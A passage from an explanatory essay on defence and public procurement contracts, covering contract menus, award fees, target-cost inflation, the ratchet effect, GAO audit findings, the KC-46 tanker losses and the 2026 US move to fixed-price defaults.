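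Their remedy is to replace the fixed price with a cost-sharing contract and keep reimbursement as the alternative. This pair secures more than 2/e (about 73.6 percent) of the possible gain for every cost distribution in the family they analysed. It secures more than 80 percent in the case where Rogerson's pair secures less than 20 percent. It also stayed above 2/e in simulations with bell-shaped distributions, which are probably more realistic. In the illustration, the best version has a share of two-thirds and secures 89 percent of the gain.

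These percentages can exaggerate the problem. With the illustration's effort costs, in the case where Rogerson's pair does so badly, innate costs range from $110 million to $210 million and average $190 million. The best possible contract then saves the buyer about $270,000 compared with full reimbursement. Rogerson's pair saves about $50,000 and Chu and Sappington's about $220,000, a difference of less than 0.1 percent of the cost of the job. When the buyer is this uncertain and the firm probably has high costs, no contract does much better than full reimbursement.

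The choice of pair matters more when the range is moderate. If innate costs run from $110 million to $150 million and again tend towards the high end, the best possible contract saves $3.7 million on a job that averages $142 million. Rogerson's pair saves $2 million, and Chu and Sappington's saves $3.6 million. Every firm accepts the 60 percent share in Chu and Sappington's pair, so the buyer could leave out the reimbursement option and save almost as much with one incentive contract as with the most elaborate menu.

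Brown and Sappington (2018) reach a similar conclusion in *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation of Distributed Energy*, which studies electricity distribution companies that manage small-scale energy projects. Letting the company choose among several cost-sharing policies typically brought minimal gains over a single policy.

### Why buyers rarely offer menus

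British regulators adopted menus of contracts, which counters the obvious objection to Laffont and Tirole that buyers would be using menus by now if they were useful. *Menu regulation* (2008), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes how the regulators offered companies a range of cost-sharing arrangements, using a version of Laffont and Tirole's model with a continuous menu. A regulator sets terms for several similar companies at once, which makes it easier to estimate the range of costs and spreads the work of designing the menu. A weapons buyer dealing with a single contractor has neither advantage.

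A mix of fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts across an industry does not necessarily mean that firms chose from a menu. Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2010), in *Contract Choice, Incentives, and Political Capture in the Public Sector*, tested the menu explanation on French urban transport and found that an unsophisticated regulator subject to political influence explained the contracts better.

The small gains from longer menus explain some of the reluctance, and so does the information needed to design a good menu. To calculate the lines, the buyer must know how likely each innate cost is and how hard it is for the firm to save money. It can estimate the first from past cost-plus contracts, since firms under those contracts have no reason to make special efforts. The same contracts reveal almost nothing about how firms would respond to an incentive. *Robustness of simple menus of contracts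 in cost-based procurement* (Garrett, 2014) considers a buyer that doesn't know the firm's attitude to effort and judges each scheme by its worst case. A simple menu has the best worst case, and no other scheme with an equally good worst case does at least as well in every case and better in some. A buyer that doesn't know how firms would respond therefore has a reason to keep its menu short, but not necessarily to do without one.

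Officials may also fear the publicity when a contractor chooses the fixed price and makes a large profit. British utilities earned such high profits under the incentive regulation of the 1980s and 1990s that the Blair government imposed a windfall tax on them. Garrett (2021), in *Payoff implications of incentive contracting*, studies what we can infer about who benefits without knowing how firms respond to incentives. If the buyer chooses the best contract and all innate costs in the range are equally likely, the buyer's expected gain is at least as large as the firm's expected rent. This guarantee, which in the illustration is met exactly, with both at $3.3 million, tends to be better for the buyer when most firms have low costs and a few have very high ones, as empirical studies usually seem to find. A large profit therefore doesn't show that the buyer made a bad deal.

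In other models, sorting firms is not worthwhile. *Optimal Procurement Contract with Cost Overruns* (Thomas, 2019) considers a job that either meets its planned cost or overruns, and a firm with limited liability. The buyer does best to offer every firm the same scheme, whatever its efficiency. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) starts from a cost that Laffont and Tirole leave out, that of creating the evidence that would prove a breach, which the principal must do as well as write the contract. Only the fixed-price contract needs no cost audit, so a buyer with weak auditors might reasonably offer it alone.

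The most serious obstacle to using these menus for weapons is probably that buyers negotiate with the same firm again. A firm that chooses the fixed price reveals that its costs are low, and the buyer can use this information in the next negotiation. Caillaud and colleagues point out that the model requires the buyer to commit to using what it learns only in the agreed way. If the buyer could make that commitment, and the firm's innate cost stayed the same, the buyer would offer the original menu each time.

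Suppose the buyer in the two-cost example needs a second, identical job next year and cannot make such a promise. If a low-cost firm chooses the fixed price, it earns $240,000 this year, but the buyer learns its cost and offers $1.1 million next year, which leaves the firm no profit. If the firm instead takes the 60 percent share and finishes at $1.4 million to pass for a high-cost firm, it earns $160,000 this year, $80,000 less. The buyer then offers a fixed price of $1.5 million next year, and the firm earns $400,000 on the second job.

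The buyer would have to raise this year's fixed price from $1.34 million to $1.66 million to make it worthwhile for the low-cost firm to reveal its cost. At that price the high-cost firm would also accept, earn $160,000 and decline next year's job at $1.1 million, so the menu would no longer separate the two firms. A contractor on a long production run with annual price negotiations has the same reason to hide how cheaply it can work.

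## Award fees: paying for judged performance

A cost formula rewards a contractor only for saving money, but the buyer of a missile or a satellite may care more about whether it works. If the buyer cannot define a measure of quality, responsiveness or invention in advance, it can use a cost-plus-award-fee contract (CPAF) and judge the work afterwards.

### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

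Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use teachers' pay to illustrate the problem. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests don't cover. Similarly, a contractor rewarded for cutting costs may neglect a product's reliability.

Suppose, as in the earlier example (k = 0.05), that a contractor saves $20 million under a fixed price and proportionally less under a lower share. Assume also that nobody minds risk. On one job, an inspector checks quality, so the contractor can't save money by neglecting it. On another, nobody can check quality until years after delivery, and each dollar saved costs the buyer 60 cents in lost reliability.

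| Contractor's share | Saving | Cost of effort | Net gain if quality is checked | Reliability lost if not | Net gain if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nil | nil | nil | nil | nil |
| 0.2 | $4.0m | $0.4m | $3.6m | $2.4m | $1.2m |
| 0.4 | $8.0m | $1.6m | $6.4m | $4.8m | $1.6m |
| 0.6 | $12.0m | $3.6m | $8.4m | $7.2m | $1.2m |
| 1 | $20.0m | $10.0m | $10.0m | $12.0m | loss of $2.0m |

The best share falls from 1 to 0.4 when nobody can check quality. In this model it equals 1 minus the quality lost per dollar saved, so a buyer that loses more than a dollar of quality for each dollar saved should reimburse the full cost. Risk aversion lowers the share further. On the job with σ = 40, where the best share was 0.38, losing 60 cents of quality per dollar saved lowers it to 0.15. The table also shows that inspection would be worth up to $8.4 million to this buyer.

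The effect reverses if work on each task also helps with the other. A factory that reduces scrap by finding the cause of its defects also delivers better products, which strengthens the case for a high share.

Sometimes the best incentive is none, which may explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. Such a bonus would draw the builder's attention away from courtesy and detail. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the builder willingly gives the job some attention without extra pay. Under a flat payment, it has no preference about how to divide its time, so the owner can ask for a sensible balance. Commercial construction contracts do include such bonuses because, Holmstrom and Milgrom argue, the work is standardised and the buyer can specify and check its quality. They acknowledge that homeowners may instead avoid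 these bonuses because they change the design so often that a deadline clause would not last.

The renovation result depends on the contractor working conscientiously without being rewarded for it. That is plausible for a builder who gets jobs through recommendations, but less so for a weapons maker trying to find work for its idle engineers.

Another remedy is to separate the tasks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who can divide many small tasks between two workers does best by giving one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other worker the rest. A buyer could similarly put routine production under a fixed price and give design work to a different team under an award fee.

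Quality can suffer even if the contractor has attention to spare, because a contractor that bears costs also bears the cost of quality. If a more reliable seal adds $1 million to the cost of a rocket, the contractor pays all of it under a fixed price, $500,000 under a 50/50 share and nothing under full reimbursement. In *Provision of quality and power of incentive schemes in regulated industries*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) distinguish between products whose quality customers can judge before buying and products whose quality they can judge only through use. When customers can judge quality before buying, a regulator can reward sales, and a concern for quality may favour either fixed prices or cost-plus. When they can judge it only through use, the regulator can't infer quality from current sales, so the rule for reimbursing cost has to encourage both quality and savings. A new rocket is usually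 of this second kind. Tirole (2018) lists careful monitoring of quality first among the practical implications of strong cost incentives.

Full reimbursement removes the contractor's reason to reject the better seal but doesn't give it a reason to look for one, which the award fee is meant to do.

### How an award-fee contract works

Under *FAR Overhaul*, a US agency must first establish that the work is too complex or uncertain for objective targets set in advance. It must also expect an award fee to improve the chances of success enough to justify the cost of monitoring. The agency then writes an award-fee plan, which sets out the criteria, evaluation periods, total award pool and amount available in each period. The criteria must relate to the contract's objectives for cost, schedule and technical performance.

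Suppose a two-year contract has an estimated cost of $100 million, a base fee of $2 million and an award pool of $8 million, divided equally among four six-month periods. The contractor receives the base fee whatever its ratings. The base fee is optional. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that about 60 percent of defence CPAF contracts had none. Defence rules at the time capped the base fee at 3 percent of contract value. Award pools were usually larger, most often 7, 10 or 15 percent.

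At the end of each period, officials who have monitored the work report to an award-fee board. The contractor can submit its own assessment, according to the military guides that GAO reviewed. The board recommends a rating to a fee-determining official, who decides how much the contractor has earned. The bands below come from *Subpart 16.4* as it stood before the overhaul.

| Rating | Share of the period's pool | Award from a $2m pool | What the contractor has done |
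|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 91–100% | $1.82m–$2m | Exceeded almost all significant criteria |
| Very good | 76–90% | $1.52m–$1.8m | Exceeded many |
| Good | 51–75% | $1.02m–$1.5m | Exceeded some |
| Satisfactory | Up to 50% | Up to $1m | Met the contract's overall requirements |
| Unsatisfactory | 0% | Nil | Failed to meet them |

If the official awards 85, 60, 0 and 95 percent in the four periods, the contractor earns $4.8 million from the pool and a total fee of $6.8 million. It permanently loses the other $3.2 million because the rules prohibit moving unearned fee into a later period, which is called rollover.

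The government has sole discretion over the amount of the award fee and the method used to determine it, so the contractor accepts the contract without knowing what fee a given result will earn.

The 2026 text kept the government's discretion, the ban on rollover and the requirement to use set ratings and percentages. The largest change is that a big CPAF contract now needs the agency head's approval, like other contracts that are not fixed-price. The approval threshold is lower for NASA ($35 million) and most civilian agencies ($10 million) than for defence. Research and early development are exempt, so many of the contracts best suited to an award fee do not need this approval.

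A smaller change to the definition of a CPAF contract may also matter. The old definition required an award large enough to motivate excellence, while the new one gives that motivation only as the award's purpose.

### The contractor's share of an overrun

If cost control is not among the criteria, the contractor's share of cost, s, is zero. In the example, the cost could rise from $100 million to $120 million and the contractor would still receive its full fee for good technical work.

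Suppose instead that the plan assigns a quarter of the pool, $2 million, to cost control, and that the board reduces this amount in proportion to the overrun, reaching zero at an overrun of $20 million. The contractor then loses 10 cents for each dollar of overrun, so s is 0.1. Beyond $20 million, s returns to zero unless the board judges overall performance unsatisfactory, in which case the contractor loses the whole pool for that period.

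The contractor also has to guess how the board will react. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that the board will reduce the fee for an overrun, its expected share of the overrun is 2 percent. Current rules make it hard to justify a plan that ignores cost, but they don't set a minimum weight for cost.

A buyer can also add an award fee to a fixed price. The price includes a normal profit and pays for satisfactory work, and any award is extra. The contractor still bears the full cost of improving quality, so the award has to cover it. Suppose the $1 million seal is worth $3 million to the buyer. A fixed-price contractor will fit it only if it expects the award to rise by more than $1 million. A CPAF contractor needs only a small increase, because the buyer reimburses the cost of the seal. But the CPAF contractor would also fit a $1 million seal worth only $100,000 to the buyer if it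 thought the seal would impress the board.

Since 2026, the fixed-price version has not needed the agency head's justification if the award depends only on factors other than cost. Some buyers may choose it for this reason, even for work better suited to reimbursement.

### What defence buyers paid for

GAO's 2005 review sampled 93 of 597 defence contracts with award or incentive fees that were active between fiscal years 1999 and 2003. Of the 93, 66 had award fees, and GAO obtained complete payment records for 63 of those. From these records, it estimated that the Pentagon had paid a median of 90 percent of the available award fee, and about $8 billion in total. Contractors received 70 percent or less of the available fee in only 9 percent of evaluation periods, and nothing in 1 percent.

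A contractor that responds well to an incentive should earn most of it, so high payments alone don't prove that the fees failed. The programmes' results are a better test. GAO singled out four programmes with serious cost growth and delays. The last column of the table shows the fee that each main contractor failed to earn, divided by the programme's cost growth.

| Programme | Growth in development cost | Award fee paid to main contractor | Unearned fee per dollar of cost growth |
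|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | $3.7bn (41%) | 85% | 1.0 cent |
| F/A-22 fighter | $10.2bn (47%) | 91% | 0.8 cents |
| Joint Strike Fighter | $10.1bn (30%) | 100% | nil |
| Space-Based Infrared System High | $3.7bn (99.5%) | 74% | 1.5 cents |

The ratings were somewhat related to cost. The programme whose cost grew most in percentage terms paid the smallest part of its fee, and the one whose cost grew least paid the largest. But the penalties were tiny. Even if the boards withheld fee only because of overruns, the penalties were equivalent to a contractor's share of around 1 percent. The figure is rough because the main contractor was not responsible for all of the programme's cost.

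GAO acknowledged that the Pentagon contributed to such problems by starting programmes with unrealistic estimates, unstable requirements and immature technology. A board could reasonably decide not to blame the contractor for these, and one reason to use an award fee is that it allows that judgement. But boards rarely used this freedom to give a low rating, which is harder to explain.

The criteria are part of the explanation. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award money, $28 million, depended on management matters such as responsiveness to officials, the accuracy of proposals and the punctuality of paperwork. Earlier research that GAO reviewed found that many board members started from the full fee and looked for reasons to deduct from it, instead of starting from zero and asking what the contractor had earned. Board members had received training on an estimated 88 percent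 of award-fee contracts, so lack of preparation was probably not the main problem.

Officials on the contracts were more positive. They believed the fees had improved performance on 77 percent of contracts with award or incentive fees, and they cited closer attention from contractors' managers. The Pentagon had no data to test this and didn't track how much it paid in fees.

The auditors recommended tying fees to results and cited the Airborne Laser, a missile defence programme whose contractor had been paid 95 percent of the available fee despite rising costs and delays. In 2002 the Missile Defense Agency rewrote the fee plan to reward a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the date and received none of the $73.6 million available. The new plan was stricter because it replaced most of the judgement with a target set in advance. A buyer that can define such a target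 has less need for an award fee, and the contractor may neglect whatever the target leaves out.

GAO found another approach in a ballistic missile programme, where the buyer could take back award fees if it later discovered overruns or defects. This lets the buyer judge the work while it is under way and still act on defects that appear only in use. It also makes the contractor's income uncertain for longer, so a cautious firm would want more money to accept it.

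The department accepted much of the criticism but defended paying some award fee for satisfactory work. This was reasonable where a contract had no base fee, since the contractor would otherwise earn nothing for doing what it had promised. GAO replied that the base fee existed to reward satisfactory work. GAO's case was stronger on fixed-price contracts, where the price already included a normal profit. Six of the eight fixed-price contracts in its sample nevertheless paid at least half of the award fee for satisfactory work.

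### The ban on second chances

Before the reforms, a contractor that lost part of its fee could often earn it later through rollover. About half of defence award-fee contracts used rollover, and GAO estimated that it gave contractors a second chance to earn $669 million. When a board rolled fee over, it moved an average of 86 percent of the unearned amount. In the example above, a contractor that received 60 percent of a $2 million pool would lose $800,000 without rollover. With the average rollover, it would lose $112,000 and could still earn the other $688,000. The Joint Strike Fighter programme rolled over all unearned fee, which is why its contractor's payments count as 100 percent. According to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*, Congress later cut that programme's budget by almost $65 million in one year because the programme had carried forward unpaid fees.

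In its defence acts for fiscal years 2007 and 2009, Congress ordered changes to award fees, and the White House's procurement office issued guidance in December 2007. The rule in the Federal Register (2009) put these changes and the guidance into the FAR in October 2009. It introduced the rating bands, barred award fees for performance below satisfactory, banned rollover and required agencies to collect data on the fees they paid. The limit of 50 percent for satisfactory work was a compromise between GAO's position and the Pentagon's.

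The agencies that wrote the rule argued that rollover weakened each rating, because the contractor could still earn the money later. They also suggested that second chances might have made evaluators more conservative in their ratings. If so, a drawback of the ban is that officials may be more reluctant to withhold money now that the contractor can't earn it later. Some of the leniency that used to take the form of rollover may now appear as higher ratings.

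NASA had similar problems with Boeing's contract for the core stages of the Space Launch System, a heavy rocket. In 2018 its Inspector General found that NASA had rated Boeing "excellent" or "very good" in all six evaluation periods since 2012 and had paid $323 million, or 90 percent of the available award and incentive fees. The contract was heading for about twice its planned cost, and the Inspector General questioned nearly $64 million of the fees. The case is a weak test of the 2009 rule, which covered only new contracts, because Boeing's dated from 2007.

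### Discretion and reputation

Some practitioners value the award fee because it relies on judgement. A commentary in SpaceNews argued that subjective criteria give the fee-determining official (FDO) more power than almost any other type of contract does. In *Why Didn't the DoD Defend their FDO's Listed in GAO Report 06-66?*, Gill (2011) described GAO's review as an indictment of these officials and asked why their department had not defended them.

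The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy set out in 1994 when a bonus based on the payer's judgement can work. Such a bonus is hard to enforce in court, so the payer can save money by claiming that good work was poor. It will pay honestly if it would lose more from a reputation for cheating than it would save. Suppose a trusted award fee is worth $400,000 a year more to a buyer than its next best contract. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that gain is worth $4 million if it continues indefinitely, so the contractor can believe a promise of up to $4 million at a time. If the buyer expects to make no further purchases, the contractor has no such reason to believe any promise.

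A good formula can undermine this trust. If a new cost formula made the next best contract nearly as useful, the buyer might gain only $100,000 a year from the award fee. It would then have less to lose by breaking its promise, so it could credibly promise no more than $1 million. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found that a sufficiently good formula can make a discretionary bonus impossible, even where the bonus would have worked better than the formula.

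The audits found that buyers paid too much rather than too little. The fee-determining official doesn't keep the money that a low rating saves, but does have to deal with an unhappy contractor. A strict rating today might encourage more effort in later years, but by then the official may have moved on, and much of the benefit may go to other programmes that use the same contractor. A reputation for fair ratings therefore needs support from a level above the individual programme.

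Agencies may influence contractors more through the prospect of future business than through the fee itself. Research going back to the 1960s, which GAO cited, found that contractors often care more about winning the next contract than about earning extra profit on the current one. If an agency used its ratings to choose later contractors, a low rating could matter even where the award pool was small, but only if the agency's boards were willing to give low ratings.

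## Setting targets, checking costs and what the record shows

A cost formula leaves less to the buyer's judgement than an award fee does, but it depends on a reliable target cost, which the parties agree before the work starts, and a reliable final cost, which the buyer audits afterwards. The contractor receives a share, s, of the difference between the two, so it can profit by raising the target as well as by lowering the final cost.

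Suppose a job will cost $100 million unless the contractor finds a better way to do it. The target profit is $10 million and s is 0.5.

| | Honest target, no saving | Inflated target, no saving | Honest target, real saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target cost | $100m | $110m | $100m |
| Final cost | $100m | $100m | $90m |
| Recorded underrun | nil | $10m | $10m |
| Contractor's profit | $10m | $15m | $15m |
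| Buyer pays | $110m | $115m | $105m |

A contractor that persuades the buyer to raise the target cost by $10 million earns an extra $5 million without saving anything. It reports the same underrun and profit as a contractor that cut its costs by $10 million, but the buyer pays $10 million more.

Each dollar added to the target is worth s dollars to the contractor, the same as a dollar of real savings. The same $10 million exaggeration would earn $2 million with a 20 percent share and $10 million under a fixed price. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore as strong as the incentive to save, and exaggerating takes less work. The gain is often larger than s times the exaggeration, because negotiators tend to set the target profit and the ceiling price as percentages of target cost. With a target profit of 10 percent and a ceiling of 120 percent, the inflated target also adds $1 million of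 target profit and moves the point of total assumption from $120 million to $132 million.

Targets can also be too low. Firms sometimes underbid to win later orders, and an official who wants a programme approved has a reason to accept an optimistic estimate.

### Facts and forecasts

Rival bids discourage contractors from exaggerating their cost estimates, but many defence contracts have only one bidder. US buyers then rely mainly on disclosure. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires a contractor to hand over the facts behind its estimate, such as suppliers' quotations and past labour hours, and to certify that they are accurate, complete and current. Contracts with adequate price competition and purchases of commercial products are exempt. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 raised the disclosure threshold from $2.5 million to $10 million for defence contracts signed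 after 30 June 2026.

Suppose a contractor has a new quotation of $24 million for engines but includes $30 million in its estimate, based on an old quotation. With a 50/50 share, the $6 million error raises the final price by $3 million. If auditors find the newer quotation, the government can lower the target by $6 million and recover the $3 million.

The certificate covers facts but not judgements such as forecasts. If the last unit took 1,000 hours, the contractor must disclose that number. It may still forecast 1,100 hours for the next unit because it expects to hire inexperienced staff, and nobody can prove the forecast dishonest. Forecasts like this make up most of the estimate for a new weapon, so the law works best on repeat orders, where the buyer already knows the most about the cost.

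### When good results lower the next target

On repeat orders, the buyer can base the next target on the last actual cost. This corrects an inflated target but also penalises a contractor for saving money, a problem economists call the ratchet effect.

Suppose a contractor builds five annual lots at a target cost of $100 million each, with a 50/50 share. A new method would save $10 million on every lot but cost the contractor $8 million that it cannot bill. If the target stays at $100 million, the contractor's share of the savings is $25 million, so it adopts the method. If the buyer resets each target to the previous year's cost, the contractor receives only $5 million, all in the first year, which is 10 percent of the total savings. Because that is less than the $8 million it would spend, the contractor does not adopt the method, and the $50 million in savings is lost.

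The contractor has a better reason to save on the last lot because no later target depends on the result, but that is also when the saving is worth least. A buyer could avoid the problem by pricing all five lots at the start, though any error in the target would then last five years. American rules encourage the opposite. *FAR Overhaul* tells contracting officers to avoid long use of cost reimbursement once experience provides a basis for firmer pricing, which is sensible for the buyer but strengthens the ratchet.

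Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort found in *The Cost of Contract Renegotiation* (2013) that French local authorities paid bus operators larger subsidies after a cost-plus contract than after a fixed-price one. They estimated that society would gain significantly if authorities could commit to terms for longer, but that most of the gain would go to the operators. An authority that cares mainly about its own budget would therefore have little reason to commit.

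### Padding and shifting

A contractor can also inflate the final cost by charging the buyer for spending that benefits only the contractor. Laffont and Tirole (1992) studied this practice, and the risk that an auditor might collude with the contractor, in *Cost Padding, Auditing and Collusion*.

The larger the contractor's share, the less it gains from padding. Each dollar of padding costs the contractor s dollars, so it pads whenever the spending is worth more than that to it. A contractor with a 20 percent share would charge the contract for training staff for other projects even if each dollar of training were worth only 25 cents to it, but a contractor with a 50 percent share would not.

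But a high share also encourages the contractor to book its hours to another contract, which distorts comparisons between contract types. If a firm moves $1 million of hours from a fixed-price contract to a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract with the same buyer, the first job appears to cost $1 million less and the second $1 million more. The fixed price would then appear to have improved efficiency.

Suppose that when auditors catch the firm, they reverse the charge and add a penalty equal to it. The firm gains $1 million if it isn't caught and loses $1 million if it is, so auditors must catch more than half of such transfers to deter them. If the first contract has a 50/50 share, the firm gains only $500,000 by moving the hours, and catching more than a third is enough.

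Direct labour and materials are fairly easy to trace to a contract. Overheads are harder, because a factory's rent and management serve several contracts and someone has to choose a rule for dividing their costs. *FAR Overhaul* allows cost reimbursement only if the contractor's accounting system can separate and allocate the costs of each contract, and allows FPIF only if the system can support negotiation of the final cost. These conditions make an audit possible, but they don't determine how to divide overheads fairly.

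### What an underrun leaves open

Suppose a contractor finishes $10 million under its target cost. Perhaps $4 million came from an inflated target, $3 million from falling metal prices, $1 million from hours booked elsewhere and $2 million from better methods. With a 50/50 share, the buyer pays the contractor $5 million for $2 million of real savings. An overrun is just as hard to interpret. A contractor that saved $5 million on a job with a target $15 million too low would still finish $10 million over.

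Comparisons of contract types can also mislead because buyers don't assign contract types at random. They tend to use fixed prices and strong incentives for work they understand and reimbursement for work they don't. If well-understood jobs overrun by 5 percent on average and novel ones by 25 percent, incentive contracts will appear to cut overruns by 20 percentage points even if they have no effect.

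### Defence contracts in the 1960s and after

Robert McNamara's Pentagon claimed that it saved at least ten cents for every dollar it moved out of cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. The claim rested largely on comparing costs with targets. In *A Reappraisal of Incentive Contracting Experience* (1968), the RAND economist Irving Fisher re-examined the Air Force's experience and questioned whether the better results came from lower costs, since contractors could have produced the same results by negotiating higher targets.

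McNamara's policy made the comparison even less reliable, because it left mainly the most uncertain work under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. Those contracts would probably have overrun more than the incentive contracts even if the incentives had no effect, so his department's figures couldn't settle whether McNamara was right.

*The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts* (Crocker and Reynolds, 1993) examines how the Air Force and its engine makers chose contracts in the 1970s and 1980s. It ranks contract types by how much they settled in advance, from firm fixed prices to forms that left more of the price to be settled later. The parties settled less in advance when the work was harder to foresee, and more when the contractor had a history of disputes. The study was not designed to measure savings, but it shows that contract choice depends on factors that also affect cost. A researcher who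 leaves out those factors will attribute pre-existing differences to the contract.

The 2014 edition of the Pentagon's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System*, an annual report published from 2013 to 2016, found that CPIF and FPIF contracts generally controlled costs better than other types. According to the report, asking whether a formula tied profit to results was more useful than simply dividing contracts into fixed-price and cost-type. Under firm fixed prices, contractors also had a strong reason to save, but the government did not share the savings on the current contract.

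This is the most favourable official evidence for cost formulas, and it is better than the 1960s figures because it covers many programmes over a longer period. But officials still chose which jobs got a formula. They can write a credible one only when both sides agree on a realistic target, and such jobs are less likely to go badly wrong under any contract.

### Buses and coal

Studies outside defence offer cleaner comparisons. Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive Regulatory Policies*, used data from 1985 to 1993 on 59 French urban transport networks, where some operators had fixed-price contracts and others had cost-plus. They estimated a cost model that separated an operator's innate efficiency from its effort, then compared each type of contract with the best an authority could offer. Cost-plus did worse than every version of the best contract they considered. Fixed-price contracts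 did better, falling between the best contract for an authority that knows the operators' efficiency and the best for one that doesn't.

Nobody observes effort directly, so the result depends on the model, which estimates the effort of fixed-price operators partly by assuming that they respond to their incentives. If authorities gave fixed prices to operators whose costs were already low for reasons the model leaves out, the estimates would exaggerate the effect. Gagnepain and Ivaldi later found that local politics helped determine the contracts, which eases this concern somewhat because political choices need not depend on costs. Politics could still affect costs in other ways, for instance if the same politicians also influence wages.

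*When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (Cicala, 2015) studies a case in which state legislatures, not the parties, changed the incentive, which makes its effect easier to isolate. Some American states stopped letting electricity companies recover their generating costs through regulated prices. Compared with similar plants in other states, the affected power plants cut the price they paid for coal by about 12 percent but did not pay less for gas. The stronger incentive thus lowered the price of the fuel that regulators knew less about. Gas has a visible market price that they could check, whereas coal contracts vary in ways that are hard to compare.

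Both studies support strong incentives for routine services and purchases. Neither compares contracts that share overruns with firm-fixed-price contracts, and evidence from a bus network that runs the same routes every year is a poor guide to contracts for developing a missile.

### Navy ships

GAO examined shared overruns more directly in *Navy Shipbuilding* (2017). Over 80 percent of the Navy's shipbuilding contracts in the previous decade were FPI contracts, and GAO reviewed six of these, covering 40 ships. By December 2015 the builders had delivered 11 of the 40 ships. Costs had grown on eight of those delivered, in one case by nearly 45 percent.

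The count is weaker evidence than it looks. If each ship had an independent, even chance of cost growth, eight or more of the 11 would show it about 11 percent of the time. The size of the worst case is harder to dismiss, because under the Pentagon's usual starting point of a 50/50 share and a 120 percent ceiling, a 45 percent overrun on a $1 billion ship would cost the builder a $250 million loss.

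For most of the 40 ships, the Navy bore more of the risk than it would have under that starting point. It also added over $700 million in other incentives across the six contracts without measuring whether they improved results. GAO recommended that the Navy document its reasons for using FPI and study the added incentives.

The review could not determine whether FPI contracts save money, because so few of the Navy's ships were built under other contract types. Comparing against those few would also be unfair, because the first ship of a new design is more likely to have a cost-type contract and usually costs more than later ones, as the yard is still learning to build it.

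### A ceiling that held

Boeing's KC-46 program is the clearest recent example of a contractor paying the costs above a ceiling price. In 2011 the Air Force awarded Boeing an FPIF contract to develop a refuelling tanker from its 767 airliner, with a ceiling price of about $4.9 billion. The contract also largely set the prices of later production aircraft. Boeing's costs exceeded the ceiling, and it had to finish the original development work at its own expense.

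The losses continued long after development. *Boeing defence business takes big loss in Q3* (Selinger, 2022) reported a charge of $1.2 billion in the third quarter of 2022, when labour and parts were short. Breaking Defense (2024) reported another $700 million two years later, when a strike and the end of 767 freighter production raised Boeing's costs. According to Breaking Defense, Boeing lost a further $149 million in the third quarter of 2025, largely because it allocated more production costs to the tanker. It lost $565 million in the next quarter. *Boeing reports $565M loss on KC-46 as firm looks forward to repricing* (Defense News, 2026) attributes that loss to supply chain costs and production support at the factory in Everett, Washington.

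Estimates of the total differ. Defense One's *Boeing takes $565m hit on KC-46 tanker* (2026) puts it at roughly $8 billion, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boeing Takes First KC-46 Charge Since 2024* at more than $7 billion. Neumann (2022), in *More fiscal pain for Boeing on KC-46A Pegasus and other key programmes*, counted over $6.8 billion by November 2022. Adding the three later charges to that figure gives about $8.2 billion, so the $8 billion estimate seems closer.

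Much of the sum comes from production, so only part of it is an overrun on the $4.9 billion contract. The sum is also a poor measure of inefficiency, because Boeing bid low to beat EADS, then the parent company of Airbus, and so built part of the loss into the price. Other parts came from industry-wide shortages and from Boeing's decision to stop building 767 freighters, which had shared the production line with the tanker. Under full reimbursement, the Air Force might have paid the cost of that decision.

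The ceiling and the fixed production prices saved the Air Force several billion dollars, even compared with a 50/50 share that had no ceiling. The aircraft still arrived late. The contract called for 18 tankers by August 2017, and Boeing delivered the first in January 2019. Boeing also failed to bring its costs under control, even though it bore every extra dollar. It may have worked harder than it would have under a weaker incentive, but we can't check this because the KC-46 was not also built under a different contract.

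The Air Force may also repay some of its savings later. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, called the deal a "bad contract". Boeing has since won an order for 15 more tankers and hopes for another beyond the current programme. It plans to reprice the next contract so that "we can make money on that" (Breaking Defense, 2026). A buyer with few other suppliers can hold a contractor to a bad price on one contract, but will probably pay more on the next one.

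Boeing has also had trouble with fixed-price work other than the tanker. In its second-quarter 2026 results, Boeing (2026) reported $280 million of losses on the VC-25B, the new presidential aircraft, and a small operating loss for its defence business as a whole.

### Fixed prices by default

An executive order in April 2026 made fixed prices the federal default. The White House cited a review that found about $120 billion committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024, and argued that such contracts provide little incentive to control costs. The order also required each agency to review its ten largest non-fixed-price contracts within 90 days and try to renegotiate them. Agencies must report twice a year on the non-fixed-price contracts they approve.

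Research and early development are largely exempt, so the order is likely to affect services most, including consulting and information technology. Where the work is routine, the order fits the evidence from buses and coal, but many technology projects change as they go. Jenner & Block's *The Fix Is In* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that agencies may write fixed-price contracts for changing work and then modify them repeatedly. Each modification lets the contractor negotiate a new price without competition.

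The official notice *FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 16 and 52 (2026)* announced the implementing text on 1 July 2026, and the text's main requirements applied from 15 July. The order requires a written justification for every non-fixed-price contract, however small, but the text requires the new justification only at or above the approval thresholds. A civilian agency signing a $5 million cost-plus contract must still record its reasons in its files, but does not need to submit them to the agency head.

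The text also goes further in other ways. Rhodes and colleagues told agencies to apply it to existing contracts with at least 18 months left to run, including options, and to justify those contracts by July 2027. It also covers "firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort" contracts, under which a contractor supplies an agreed amount of work, usually for a study, for a fixed sum. Including them is sensible despite their name, because the buyer pays for effort whether or not it produces the result, and so bears the risk that the work needs more hours than planned.

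### Where cost-based incentives stand

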